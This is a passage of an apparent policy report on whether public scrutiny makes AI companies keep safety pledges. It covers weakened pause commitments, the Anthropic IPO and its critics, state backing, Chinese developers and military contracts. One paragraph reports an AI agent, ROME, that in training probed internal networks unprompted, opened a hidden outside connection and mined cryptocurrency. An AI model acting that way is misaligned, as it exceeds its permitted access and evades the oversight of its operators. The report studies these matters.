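Companies sometimes take expensive precautions without a scandal. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public because of safety concerns and gave it only to selected users (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Unlike the five cases, this wasn't a response to exposure, because nobody had caught Google breaking a promise about Argon. Google may have feared bad press if the model caused harm, but it may equally have feared lawsuits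 or the harm itself.

### Press and prosecutors together

Officials were involved in most of the larger changes, but some of those officials acted because of press coverage. Hawley's investigation cited the Reuters story, and Ofcom contacted X after days of headlines about Grok. If a journalist alerts a regulator and pressure from the regulator then makes the company change, the publicity was necessary but not sufficient.

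The clearest evidence that publicity alone can change what companies do comes from changes they made before any official demanded them. Google published its card before any regulator had publicly asked for it, and Meta deleted its passages before Hawley knew about them. But the companies also had legal reasons to be careful. New Mexico's case against Meta was already under way, and a rule that allowed chatbots to flirt with children would have looked terrible in court. Meta might have deleted the passages for that reason, whether or not it cared about its readers and users.

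### The cases nobody remembers

A change followed exposure in four of the five cases, but that is not evidence of how often exposure works. These cases are well known partly because something happened. Journalists write follow-up stories when a company backs down, and campaigners keep citing the victories, but when a company ignores a critical story, there is usually nothing more to report.

Suppose reporters expose 50 broken promises and companies respond to 10 of them, a success rate of 20%. If people later remember eight of the 10 successes but only eight of the 40 failures, someone who studied only the remembered cases would conclude that exposure works 50% of the time.

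One way to reduce this bias is to choose cases by the lapse and not by what came of it. In their 2025 coverage of Google, Fortune and TIME mentioned several lapses in safety reporting at other companies, whether or not anything had changed. Together they make a small sample:

- **OpenAI's Deep Research:** a safety report after 22 days
- **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:** a short card after 22 days, then more detail
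- **Meta's Llama 4:** a card that critics found as thin as Google's first one
- **OpenAI's GPT-4.1:** no technical safety report planned, because OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model"
- **xAI's Grok 4:** a card dated 42 days after launch

Companies published a document late for three of the five models. That record is worse than the well-known cases suggest, and it covers only the easiest kind of change. GPT-4.1 is an easily forgotten case. The missing report mattered because OpenAI was advertising the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests it had published. But OpenAI could cite a definition to justify the omission, and critics soon moved on to other models.

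A second bias works in the opposite direction. If a company keeps a promise because it fears bad press, there is no breach to report, so a researcher who collects scandals sees only the cases where deterrence failed. Meta's deletion of the passages could have gone unrecorded in the same way. If Reuters had dropped the story after sending its questions, Meta might still have changed the rule, and nobody outside the company would have known that a reporter had prompted it.

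Nobody knows how large either of these biases is, so their net effect can't be predicted. Interviews could reveal some of the quiet compliance, as Kogen's did for Ranking Digital Rights. Internal emails released in lawsuits may reveal more, since managers often write down what they are afraid of.

Watchdogs could also record promises before anyone knows whether a company will keep them. For each new model, they would note the release date, the documents the company had promised and the day each one appeared, then follow every entry for a year. The companies' own pages are a poor substitute for this record. Google's list of model cards gives the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro as 27 June 2025, when Google last updated the card, so readers can't tell from the list that the first version came out on 16 April, three weeks late.

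## Why can leading AI companies weaken their pledges under public scrutiny?

A company can also escape a promise by rewriting it to allow what it used to forbid. A watchdog that compares the company's conduct with its policy then has no breach to report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened their commitments to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this a "moving goalpost" in July 2026.

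The companies published their new frameworks even though outsiders were almost certain to notice the weaker pledges. Outsiders did notice, and they objected. Either the exposure must have done the companies little harm, or they must have expected to gain a lot.

### What the promises used to say

Anthropic's change drew the most attention. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it fell behind on its safety procedures.

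Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide that two conditions are both met. TIME reported that the conditions are that Anthropic is leading the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

If Anthropic trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, its old policy required it to stop until its safeguards were ready. The new policy lets it continue before they are ready if it believes a rival is level with it or ahead.

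The other three companies had loosened their promises too.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if it could not meet its own safety requirements | Delay only if it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower (December 2023) | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
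| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards were not ready in time (May 2024) | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop developing any model it rated "Critical" (February 2025) | Weaker by 2026, in the reviewers' judgment, with undisclosed thresholds |

OpenAI's clause has more conditions than the table shows. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. It also kept a halt for models with "Critical" capabilities. Google DeepMind's wording is looser, and one of the institute's reviewers thought this wording had effectively voided the earlier commitment.

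Anthropic offered new commitments in return. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the institute's reviewers credited the company for arranging outside reviews of its risk reports. These commitments are useful, but they concern reporting and are far easier to keep than the promise it gave up, which was about whether to build the model.

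### The companies' reasons

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Google DeepMind's framework similarly says that one company's precautions are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't take them. OpenAI's clause includes its reason, since it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Meta doesn't seem to have given a reason.

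The argument against pausing alone has some merit, because withholding a model that helps people build weapons prevents little harm if a rival has already released a similar one. Anthropic goes further in its policy, saying that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument applies to Anthropic only if it is right to consider itself careful. Every company can believe it is careful, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause.

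The argument is also hard to reconcile with the pause commitment all four signed at Seoul in 2024, which made no exception for competitors' actions.

Whether Anthropic broke its word is harder to settle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic insider pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a specific warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the insider also admitted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it.

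Anthropic's staff described a stricter standard in conversation than the written policy contained, and the company benefited from that stricter version for more than two years. Anthropic can say that it amended the policy under terms it had disclosed, but critics can also say that it let people rely on a stronger promise than it had made.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described people who now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thought Anthropic had only dropped a "veneer of safety". She had always thought its policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

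Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has kept some of its value as publicity. In September 2026, a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic defended itself by citing the policy as the document that sets out when to slow development. That description was still accurate, but a reader who remembered the old policy would have taken it to mean a much stronger commitment.

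### How a whole industry can slip together

A clause tied to competitors' conduct makes one company's promise depend on everybody else's. Suppose five leading companies each have such a clause, and each has a 20% chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year for reasons of its own. If q is that chance and n is the number of companies, then

chance that at least one relaxes = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Each promise looks 80% reliable on its own, but with these numbers there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the five companies relaxes by the end of the year. Once one has, the other four may relax too without breaking any promise, so there is only a 33% chance that all five are still bound at year's end.

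The real chances are unknown, and companies that watch each other closely won't decide independently. The clauses also allow, but don't require, a company to relax its safeguards. But they can start a cycle that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes, in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives the other companies a reason to weaken theirs.

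The order of events fits this fairly well. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their competitor clauses about a year before Anthropic's retreat, so the retreat can't have caused them, although one of the institute's reviewers wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may have encouraged later changes, such as Meta's. Anthropic said that it was itself responding to rivals.

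Support for a pause is also conditional on what other companies do. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

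Companies can make their measurements of risk, as well as their promises, depend on what competitors do. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model counted as "Critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model would not qualify if a rival's already provided the same help. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers found that several companies measured their risks against competitors' models, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. Each of ten releases could add very little to the existing danger, yet the public could face far more danger after the tenth than after the first.

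Grades that compare companies with each other don't show this kind of decline. If every company weakens its commitments by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. SaferAI scores companies on an absolute scale, but its "peer ceiling", which combines the best practices found anywhere in the industry, has a similar weakness. If the only company with a firm promise to pause withdraws it, the ceiling falls and the other companies appear closer to the best achievable standard.

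The Future of Life Institute also grades against fixed standards, so its grades should fall if every company gets worse. Its reviewers strongly criticised the retreat, but Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both in December 2025, before it dropped its pause commitment, and in July 2026, afterwards. Its B− for safety frameworks was the best of any company. The pause commitment is one part of one of the six graded domains, so improvements elsewhere can easily outweigh its loss.

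SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments "without clear justification". They suggest that companies publish a list of changes with each new version of their commitments and explain each change, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They also suggest that companies state in advance the greatest risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity. A company can lower its standard without changing the text if its thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", but everyone could see if it raised a numerical limit.

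The chemical industry's experience suggests that a collective promise is not enough to make companies improve faster. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American chemical association set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow environmental and safety codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

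King and Lenox attributed this to the programme's lack of explicit sanctions. Members could benefit from the industry's better reputation without following the codes. The comparison has limits, because famous companies and heavier polluters were more likely to join, and non-members may have copied some of the members' practices. But the researchers at least had emissions data for each plant. If members of an AI industry group fell behind on safety, outsiders would have no comparable figures to show it.

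### Why criticism costs a dominant company less

A company is dominant if its customers, staff or investors would lose a lot by leaving. The most obvious form is lock-in, where a business has built its software around one model or signed a year-long contract. But even customers who are free to move can't punish a practice that all the main suppliers share. After the four retreats, someone who left Anthropic because it had abandoned its pause commitment would have found no firmer promise at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

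Anthropic lost no visible consumer support when it dropped its pause commitment, its best-known safety promise, on 24 February 2026. Four days later, people were deleting ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Some may not have known about the dropped commitment, and others may have cared more about surveillance.

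A company can also benefit from a model it doesn't sell. If it uses its best model to help build the next one, it gains an advantage before that model has any customers who could leave. A boycott can reduce the money that funds this work, but it doesn't directly prevent the company from using a particular model internally. Employees are therefore left to apply most of the pressure over internal use.

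Founders can protect themselves from shareholders too. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single Anthropic share, which its seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and that an independent trust elects a majority of the board. An investor who disliked Anthropic's conduct could sell, but could not vote its leaders out. The arrangement protects the founders equally from investors who want less caution, so it doesn't necessarily make the company more reckless. But critics have to persuade a few founders and trustees instead of many shareholders.

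AI companies can also use their money to influence the rules. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law leaked. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), the company had secretly circulated it to lawmakers, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode asked why anyone should trust it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways than an existing bill and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic wasn't simply opposing regulation, but a company that helps write the law can influence which of its promises become binding, and a small watchdog seldom has the same access.

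Large companies can also burden their critics with subpoenas, which cost a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing to send but can take up much of a small group's year to answer. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Calvin received one. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk, which is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, but the targets saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that his group then had trouble getting insurance.

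Contracts can have a similar effect on former staff, as in Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays claims from critics and former employees that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, that the company backed down only after the public outcry over OpenAI's, and that a co-founder misdescribed the agreements.

Legal pressure hasn't silenced everyone. Johnston's name appears on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised against Anthropic in November 2026.

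### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's stock market debut is the best available test of whether investors care about criticism over safety. A statement published on Wednesday 18 November, the day before trading began, concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public, and of weakening its pledges.

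The list on *The MisAnthropic Statement* includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the coalition also included accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. This mix made the statement unusual but made its standard for Anthropic less clear. People who want a pause and people who want more speed could agree that Anthropic's branding was misleading, but they would not agree on what the company should do instead.

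David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the AI Safety Index, signed the statement, as did the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, which produces the Index. The Index ranks Anthropic first, but signing was consistent with that ranking because a C+ can be the best grade in a dangerous industry. The signatures show how little protection a top rank gives a company. They also give Anthropic grounds to question whether the reviewers are neutral.

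Investors seemed unmoved. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on the day the statement appeared (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). The $81.3 billion it raised beat the previous record, SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

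The statement had only just begun to gather support at that point. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the statement's organiser, counted more than 1,000 signatories on 24 November, five days after trading began. So when investors bought, the statement had the support of a smaller group of prominent people, most of whose complaints had been public for months.

The share price isn't enough to measure the statement's effect exactly. Studies of pollution scandals compared a company's share price before and after the news, but Anthropic had no market price before the statement. Even if the criticism had lowered the sale price by 1%, costing Anthropic about $800 million, nobody could have distinguished that from ordinary uncertainty about the value of a new share.

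*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. The statement probably did not cause the drop, because investors could read it before they made their first trade. Their worries about a possible AI bubble and volatile technology shares are likelier explanations.

Investors may even have liked the conduct that critics condemned. The Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If investors agree that it is an advantage, the accusation that Anthropic is racing to build it first gives them a reason to buy shares. The prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus also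 listed the company's safety views as a business risk, because they could attract "disproportionate regulatory action".

Anthropic did lose some allies because of the criticism. Prominent safety researchers once sympathetic to the company now openly oppose it, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the debut. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Former employees told Nolan that the company, which now has more than 5,000 staff, had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Losing allies could eventually make it harder to recruit safety researchers, which the first week's share price wouldn't show.

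Anthropic responds that it is running a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly told Calvin that responsible work at the frontier raises standards for everyone. On this view, the share sale helped safety because it gave the most careful company the money to stay ahead.

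There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before other leading companies published their own frameworks. But if rivals copy Anthropic's promises, they may also copy it when it drops one. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because rivals had not followed it closely enough, which suggests that by 2026 it no longer expected its example to be sufficient.

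### Are leading companies watched more closely?

Larger AI companies attract more scrutiny as well as more investment. A company that becomes a leading developer can expect the Future of Life Institute to grade it. General newspapers, technology sites and a computer games magazine covered Anthropic's policy change. A small developer could probably drop the same promise without anyone noticing.

Companies do seem to pay attention. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that its survey was influencing companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of them now answered it, though almost none had shown interest at first. He has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey takes little effort. The article also reported the retreat, so the same companies were answering the institute's questions while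 weakening the promises it cared about most.

In theory, a company that is far ahead could pause more easily, because it could stop for a few months and still be in front. It would therefore have less to gain from breaking its promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy keeps the possibility of a delay for this situation. However, Anthropic's leaders decide whether it is ahead, and perhaps no company will ever qualify while several have similar models.

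The five Frontier Model Forum members finished in the middle of the transparency index, which is the best evidence that large companies respond to scrutiny up to a point. They averaged about 38, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three, which averaged 15. Wan and colleagues took this as a sign that large companies avoid the bottom without aiming for the top.

Forum membership may have nothing to do with these scores, since DeepSeek and Alibaba do not belong to the Forum but scored in or near the same range. Wan and colleagues also attributed the wide differences among all 13 companies more to how much each company valued transparency than to any industry-wide pressure.

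Scrutiny may keep the large companies away from the bottom of the table, but the lowest scores can still fall. A company that only wants to avoid standing out can disclose less each year if its rivals do the same. All five Forum members scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, though the revised indicators may explain part of the fall.

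## Does public shaming work on companies that a government backs?

A company can withstand losing some customers or investors if a government replaces the business or funding they withdraw. A company is state-backed if a government owns it, funds or favours it, or depends on it as a supplier. State backing is different from market dominance, since a government can support a small company with few loyal customers or fall out with a market leader.

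### Four kinds of backing

| Kind of backing | How it works | Which pressure it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government holds enough shares to control the company | Investors, because the government can supply capital when others refuse |
| Subsidy or favour | The government treats the company as a national champion and wants it to succeed | Regulators, who may hesitate to punish it, and investors |
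| Large contracts | The armed forces or other agencies buy the company's models | Consumers and business customers, whose money matters less |
| Secrecy | The government classifies how it uses the models | All of them, because outsiders don't learn what happened |

Backing a company also gives the government influence over it. As an owner, the government can dismiss the managers, and as a large customer, it can threaten to stop buying. A state-backed company may therefore answer more to the government and less to everyone else.

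The earlier condition for keeping a promise, p × L > G, needs two more terms to allow for this:

p × (L − B) > G + C

B is the part of the loss from exposure that the government would compensate. C is the penalty the government would impose on the company for keeping the promise.

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by breaking a promise and lose $100 million if the public found out. It will keep the promise if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If government contracts would replace half the loss, the chance has to be above 40%. Now suppose the promise also hinders the government, which would cancel a $40 million contract if the company kept it. Keeping the promise then costs $60 million and exposure costs only $50 million, so the company would break the promise even if exposure were certain.

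### Does a powerful state's immunity pass to its companies?

Grant and Keohane doubted that outsiders could hold a very powerful state to account. Such a state doesn't depend on other countries' money or on markets, and no strong international legal system governs it. Other states can still criticise it, but criticism has little force when people disagree about what is legitimate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Russia tried and failed to restrain the United States by denying that an attack would be legitimate. Grant and Keohane concluded that a state with large resources and strong support at home "may be largely immune from sanctions".

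Their argument depends on public support at home. Foreign criticism does leaders little harm if their own citizens ignore or resent it, but much more if citizens start to agree with it.

Government backing doesn't automatically make a company immune to public shaming. Even the most favoured AI company has to buy chips, recruit researchers and find customers, often in other countries. Its government can protect it from some consequences of a bad reputation, but only while that suits the government, and it can't make foreign businesses trust the company's models.

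### What happened to countries that outsiders shamed

Human rights groups have publicly criticised governments for decades, so researchers can study the results across many countries. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted how many of three sources had criticised each country in a given year: Amnesty International, the Western news media (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*) and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. For the following year, she looked at political terror, such as killings and torture, and at the denial of political rights, such as fair elections.

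Terror did not fall after publicity, and some forms of it rose. Each additional source of criticism was followed by a torture score 0.047 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country criticised by all three sources would score about 0.14 higher than one criticised by none. Disappearances rose by 0.029 per source. Both results were statistically significant but small. The overall terror score, which runs from 0 to 8, also rose. For the combined count of critics, that rise was indistinguishable from zero after one year but significant after five, at about 0.2 points per source.

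Political rights often improved, but the evidence is weaker. In the basic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Hafner-Burton also ran a model that tried to account for how organisations choose their targets, since they criticise some countries much more than others with similar records. In that model, abuses of political rights fell by 0.123 points per source on a scale from 0 to 6, which was only borderline significant.

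None of this proves that criticism caused the extra torture, because critics may speak up when they see a situation is about to get worse, and controlling for past abuses can't fully remove that problem. Hafner-Burton suggests two explanations for the overall pattern. Governments can hold an election or pass a law more easily than they can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers also use violence to cancel out the political reforms they made under foreign pressure.

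She also found that shamed democracies behaved no better afterwards than shamed autocracies. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties did no better than those that had not, and often did worse on political rights.

The numbers concern torture, so they don't apply to AI companies. But the governments behaved similarly to the AI companies in the earlier scandals, which found it easier to publish a document than to accept a limit on their models.

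The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that governments often criticise rivals because they have little to lose by it. The target has no friendship to protect, can dismiss the criticism as an attack, and may win support at home by standing up to foreigners. Criticism from an ally is more believable and effective, but allies usually keep quiet to protect the relationship. The University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires* summarises her book's argument that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work.

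Terman's example is a bill against homosexuality that Ugandan legislators introduced in 2009. Some versions included the death penalty. Western governments condemned the bill, and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see it as a symbol of national independence, and politicians gained by championing it.

Foreign pressure can still succeed if it has support inside the country. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports research in which criticism by human rights organisations reduced physical abuses when local rights groups were also active, or when other governments and international bodies joined in. The effect was stronger when both conditions held. This doesn't directly contradict Hafner-Burton, who measured how many outsiders criticised a country but not whether it had local groups to take up the criticism.

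### Chinese companies

If Terman is right, Chinese AI companies should reject criticism from the American government and may even benefit from doing so. They have certainly rejected it. The Future of Life Institute collected the main exchanges for its 2026 AI Safety Index:

- **Z.ai:** In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist for advancing China's military modernisation. Z.ai said it strongly disagreed and that the decision had no factual basis.
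- **Alibaba:** In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a White House memo that accused the company of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify this. Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and the leak a "malicious PR operation" meant to undermine a trade deal.
- **DeepSeek:** In 2025 a US official said the company had given China's military and intelligence services more than access to its open models. It did not respond to questions.

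These exchanges are a poor test of Terman's theory because a company would deny a false accusation no matter who made it. They also concern military ties, an area where the American government is a direct rival. AI safety grades come from a non-profit, and Chinese companies have reacted to them in more varied ways.

Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey more than a year after the United States blacklisted the company, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer. All three operate under the same national government, so state backing alone can't explain why only one of them replied. Perhaps Z.ai wanted to reassure foreign customers, or a manager there thought the survey was worthwhile. The institute found Z.ai more transparent than the other two and credited it with some useful preparation for emergencies.

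Answering a survey takes much less effort than accepting a constraint, though. Despite earlier grades, none of the three companies had published a safety framework by June 2026, including Z.ai, which had promised one at the Seoul summit.

Other incidents suggest that Chinese companies are willing to fix specific technical problems. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek never replied to the researchers, but somebody locked the database within about 30 minutes of their first attempts to contact the company. This was another easy case, because the fix cost almost nothing and protected DeepSeek's own users and systems.

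Alibaba researchers published a paper about an embarrassing incident without any visible outside pressure. During training, an AI agent called ROME probed internal networks without instructions, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught the activity. The Index's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled the incident properly.

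#### Pressure from inside China

The Chinese government sometimes shames its own AI companies, though it chooses which failings to expose. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more personal information than users had agreed to. A Chinese company can't dismiss that as foreign hostility, and it knows that the state can follow publicity with penalties.

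Domestic rules put less pressure on companies over catastrophic risks. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessments of high-risk systems, but the institute found that those rules don't directly apply to the three companies. All three have signed safety commitments from a research body under China's industry ministry. The commitments include assessing how people might misuse advanced AI, but one of the Index's reviewers called them "generic". The institute also concluded that the ratings of all three companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than voluntary action. It described leaving the control of very advanced AI entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

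Foreign customers could ask these companies for more, especially businesses that want to see safety documents before they buy. But customers have less influence when a company releases its model's weights for anyone to download. A business that runs a downloaded model may pay the developer nothing, in which case the developer loses no revenue if the business stops using it.

Terman's theory suggests that Chinese critics would be more persuasive than American ones. The Index already has one among its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. But his grades are confidential and his comments anonymous, so readers in China can't tell which criticisms are his and see only the verdict of an American non-profit. An assessment that Chinese researchers published under their own names would be harder to dismiss as an attack by a rival, provided they were free to publish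 unwelcome findings.

### How American companies took up military work

The United States is a better test of the effect of government contracts, because its AI companies changed their policies publicly. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024. Meta made an exception to its own ban in November 2024 for American agencies, defence contractors and close allies. In February 2025, Google deleted a section of its AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The Future of Life Institute also counts Anthropic among the companies that reversed a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that the companies had dropped their limits "one after the other" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

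Google's history shows how much staff influence has declined. In 2018 at least 3,100 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion cloud contract. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, signed a letter against deeper work with the Pentagon. By 1 May newspapers were reporting that Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks.

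Government money is only one of several possible reasons for the difference. Far fewer people signed the second letter, and some may have been afraid to, because Google had fired more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over its work for Israel. Maven was worth less than $10 million, so Google lost little money by giving it up, although staff saw it as a route to larger contracts. By 2026 Google's main rivals were also working for the Pentagon, so an employee who resigned in protest would have had trouble finding a leading American AI company that refused all military work.

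Public anger changed one military contract. After people criticised OpenAI's Pentagon deal in early 2026, the company reopened the agreement, and the Pentagon accepted a new clause that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. However, the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the government could describe as accidental, and outsiders can't check what happens on classified networks.

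### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract from July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them. In early March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. A memo ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days.

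Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a judge in California rejected one supply chain risk designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other, and the restrictions also cover defence contractors who use Claude in their work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

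The contract itself was a small loss. Its $200 million ceiling equals about a quarter of 1% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its initial public offering in November. Revenue and investment aren't the same, but the comparison suggests that the company could do without this customer. The label may cost it more, since contractors might avoid Claude altogether to be sure of complying with the rules. Many consumers switched to Claude that weekend, which partly made up for the loss.

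Anthropic kept a promise even though it had a lot to lose, and the public rewarded it. A smaller company that depended on the contract might have given in. The government's reaction is also a warning to any other supplier thinking of setting limits.

### When does a government punish a company the public supports?

Two conditions seem to have mattered in Anthropic's case. Its limits restricted what the government itself could do, and the government had another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the government two days after Amodei's refusal. The government was more forgiving where it had no good substitute. In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, despite the Pentagon's label.

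The Pentagon may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to a supplier claiming a right to say no. OpenAI got a clause on domestic surveillance, one of the two subjects on which Anthropic had insisted. But the two contracts weren't identical, and OpenAI had already agreed to work with the Pentagon when it asked for the clause.

xAI had the opposite experience. It won a Pentagon contract with the same $200 million ceiling in July 2025, and that September it offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. In December the Pentagon chose Grok for a system open to about three million military and civilian staff. In January 2026, while regulators in several countries were investigating Grok's sexual images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot would go live on the Pentagon's network.

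At the time, the AI Safety Index gave xAI a D, which later fell to an F. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about Grok's access to classified networks, citing its record of antisemitic answers and advice on committing murder. A Pentagon official said the military had added Grok but wasn't using it yet. The delay could mean that someone there shared her concerns, or just that such projects take time.

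These cases fit the earlier comparison between pollution and fraud. Grok's images hurt women and children who had no dealings with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon lost little as a customer. Anthropic's refusal affected the Pentagon directly. A government that buys from an AI company will probably punish conduct that harms the government itself, whether or not the public objects.

Sometimes a government wants the same thing as safety campaigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. No scorecard has stopped a model so quickly. But the department was using legal power, which did not depend on public opinion.

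### Secrecy and the Minab school strike

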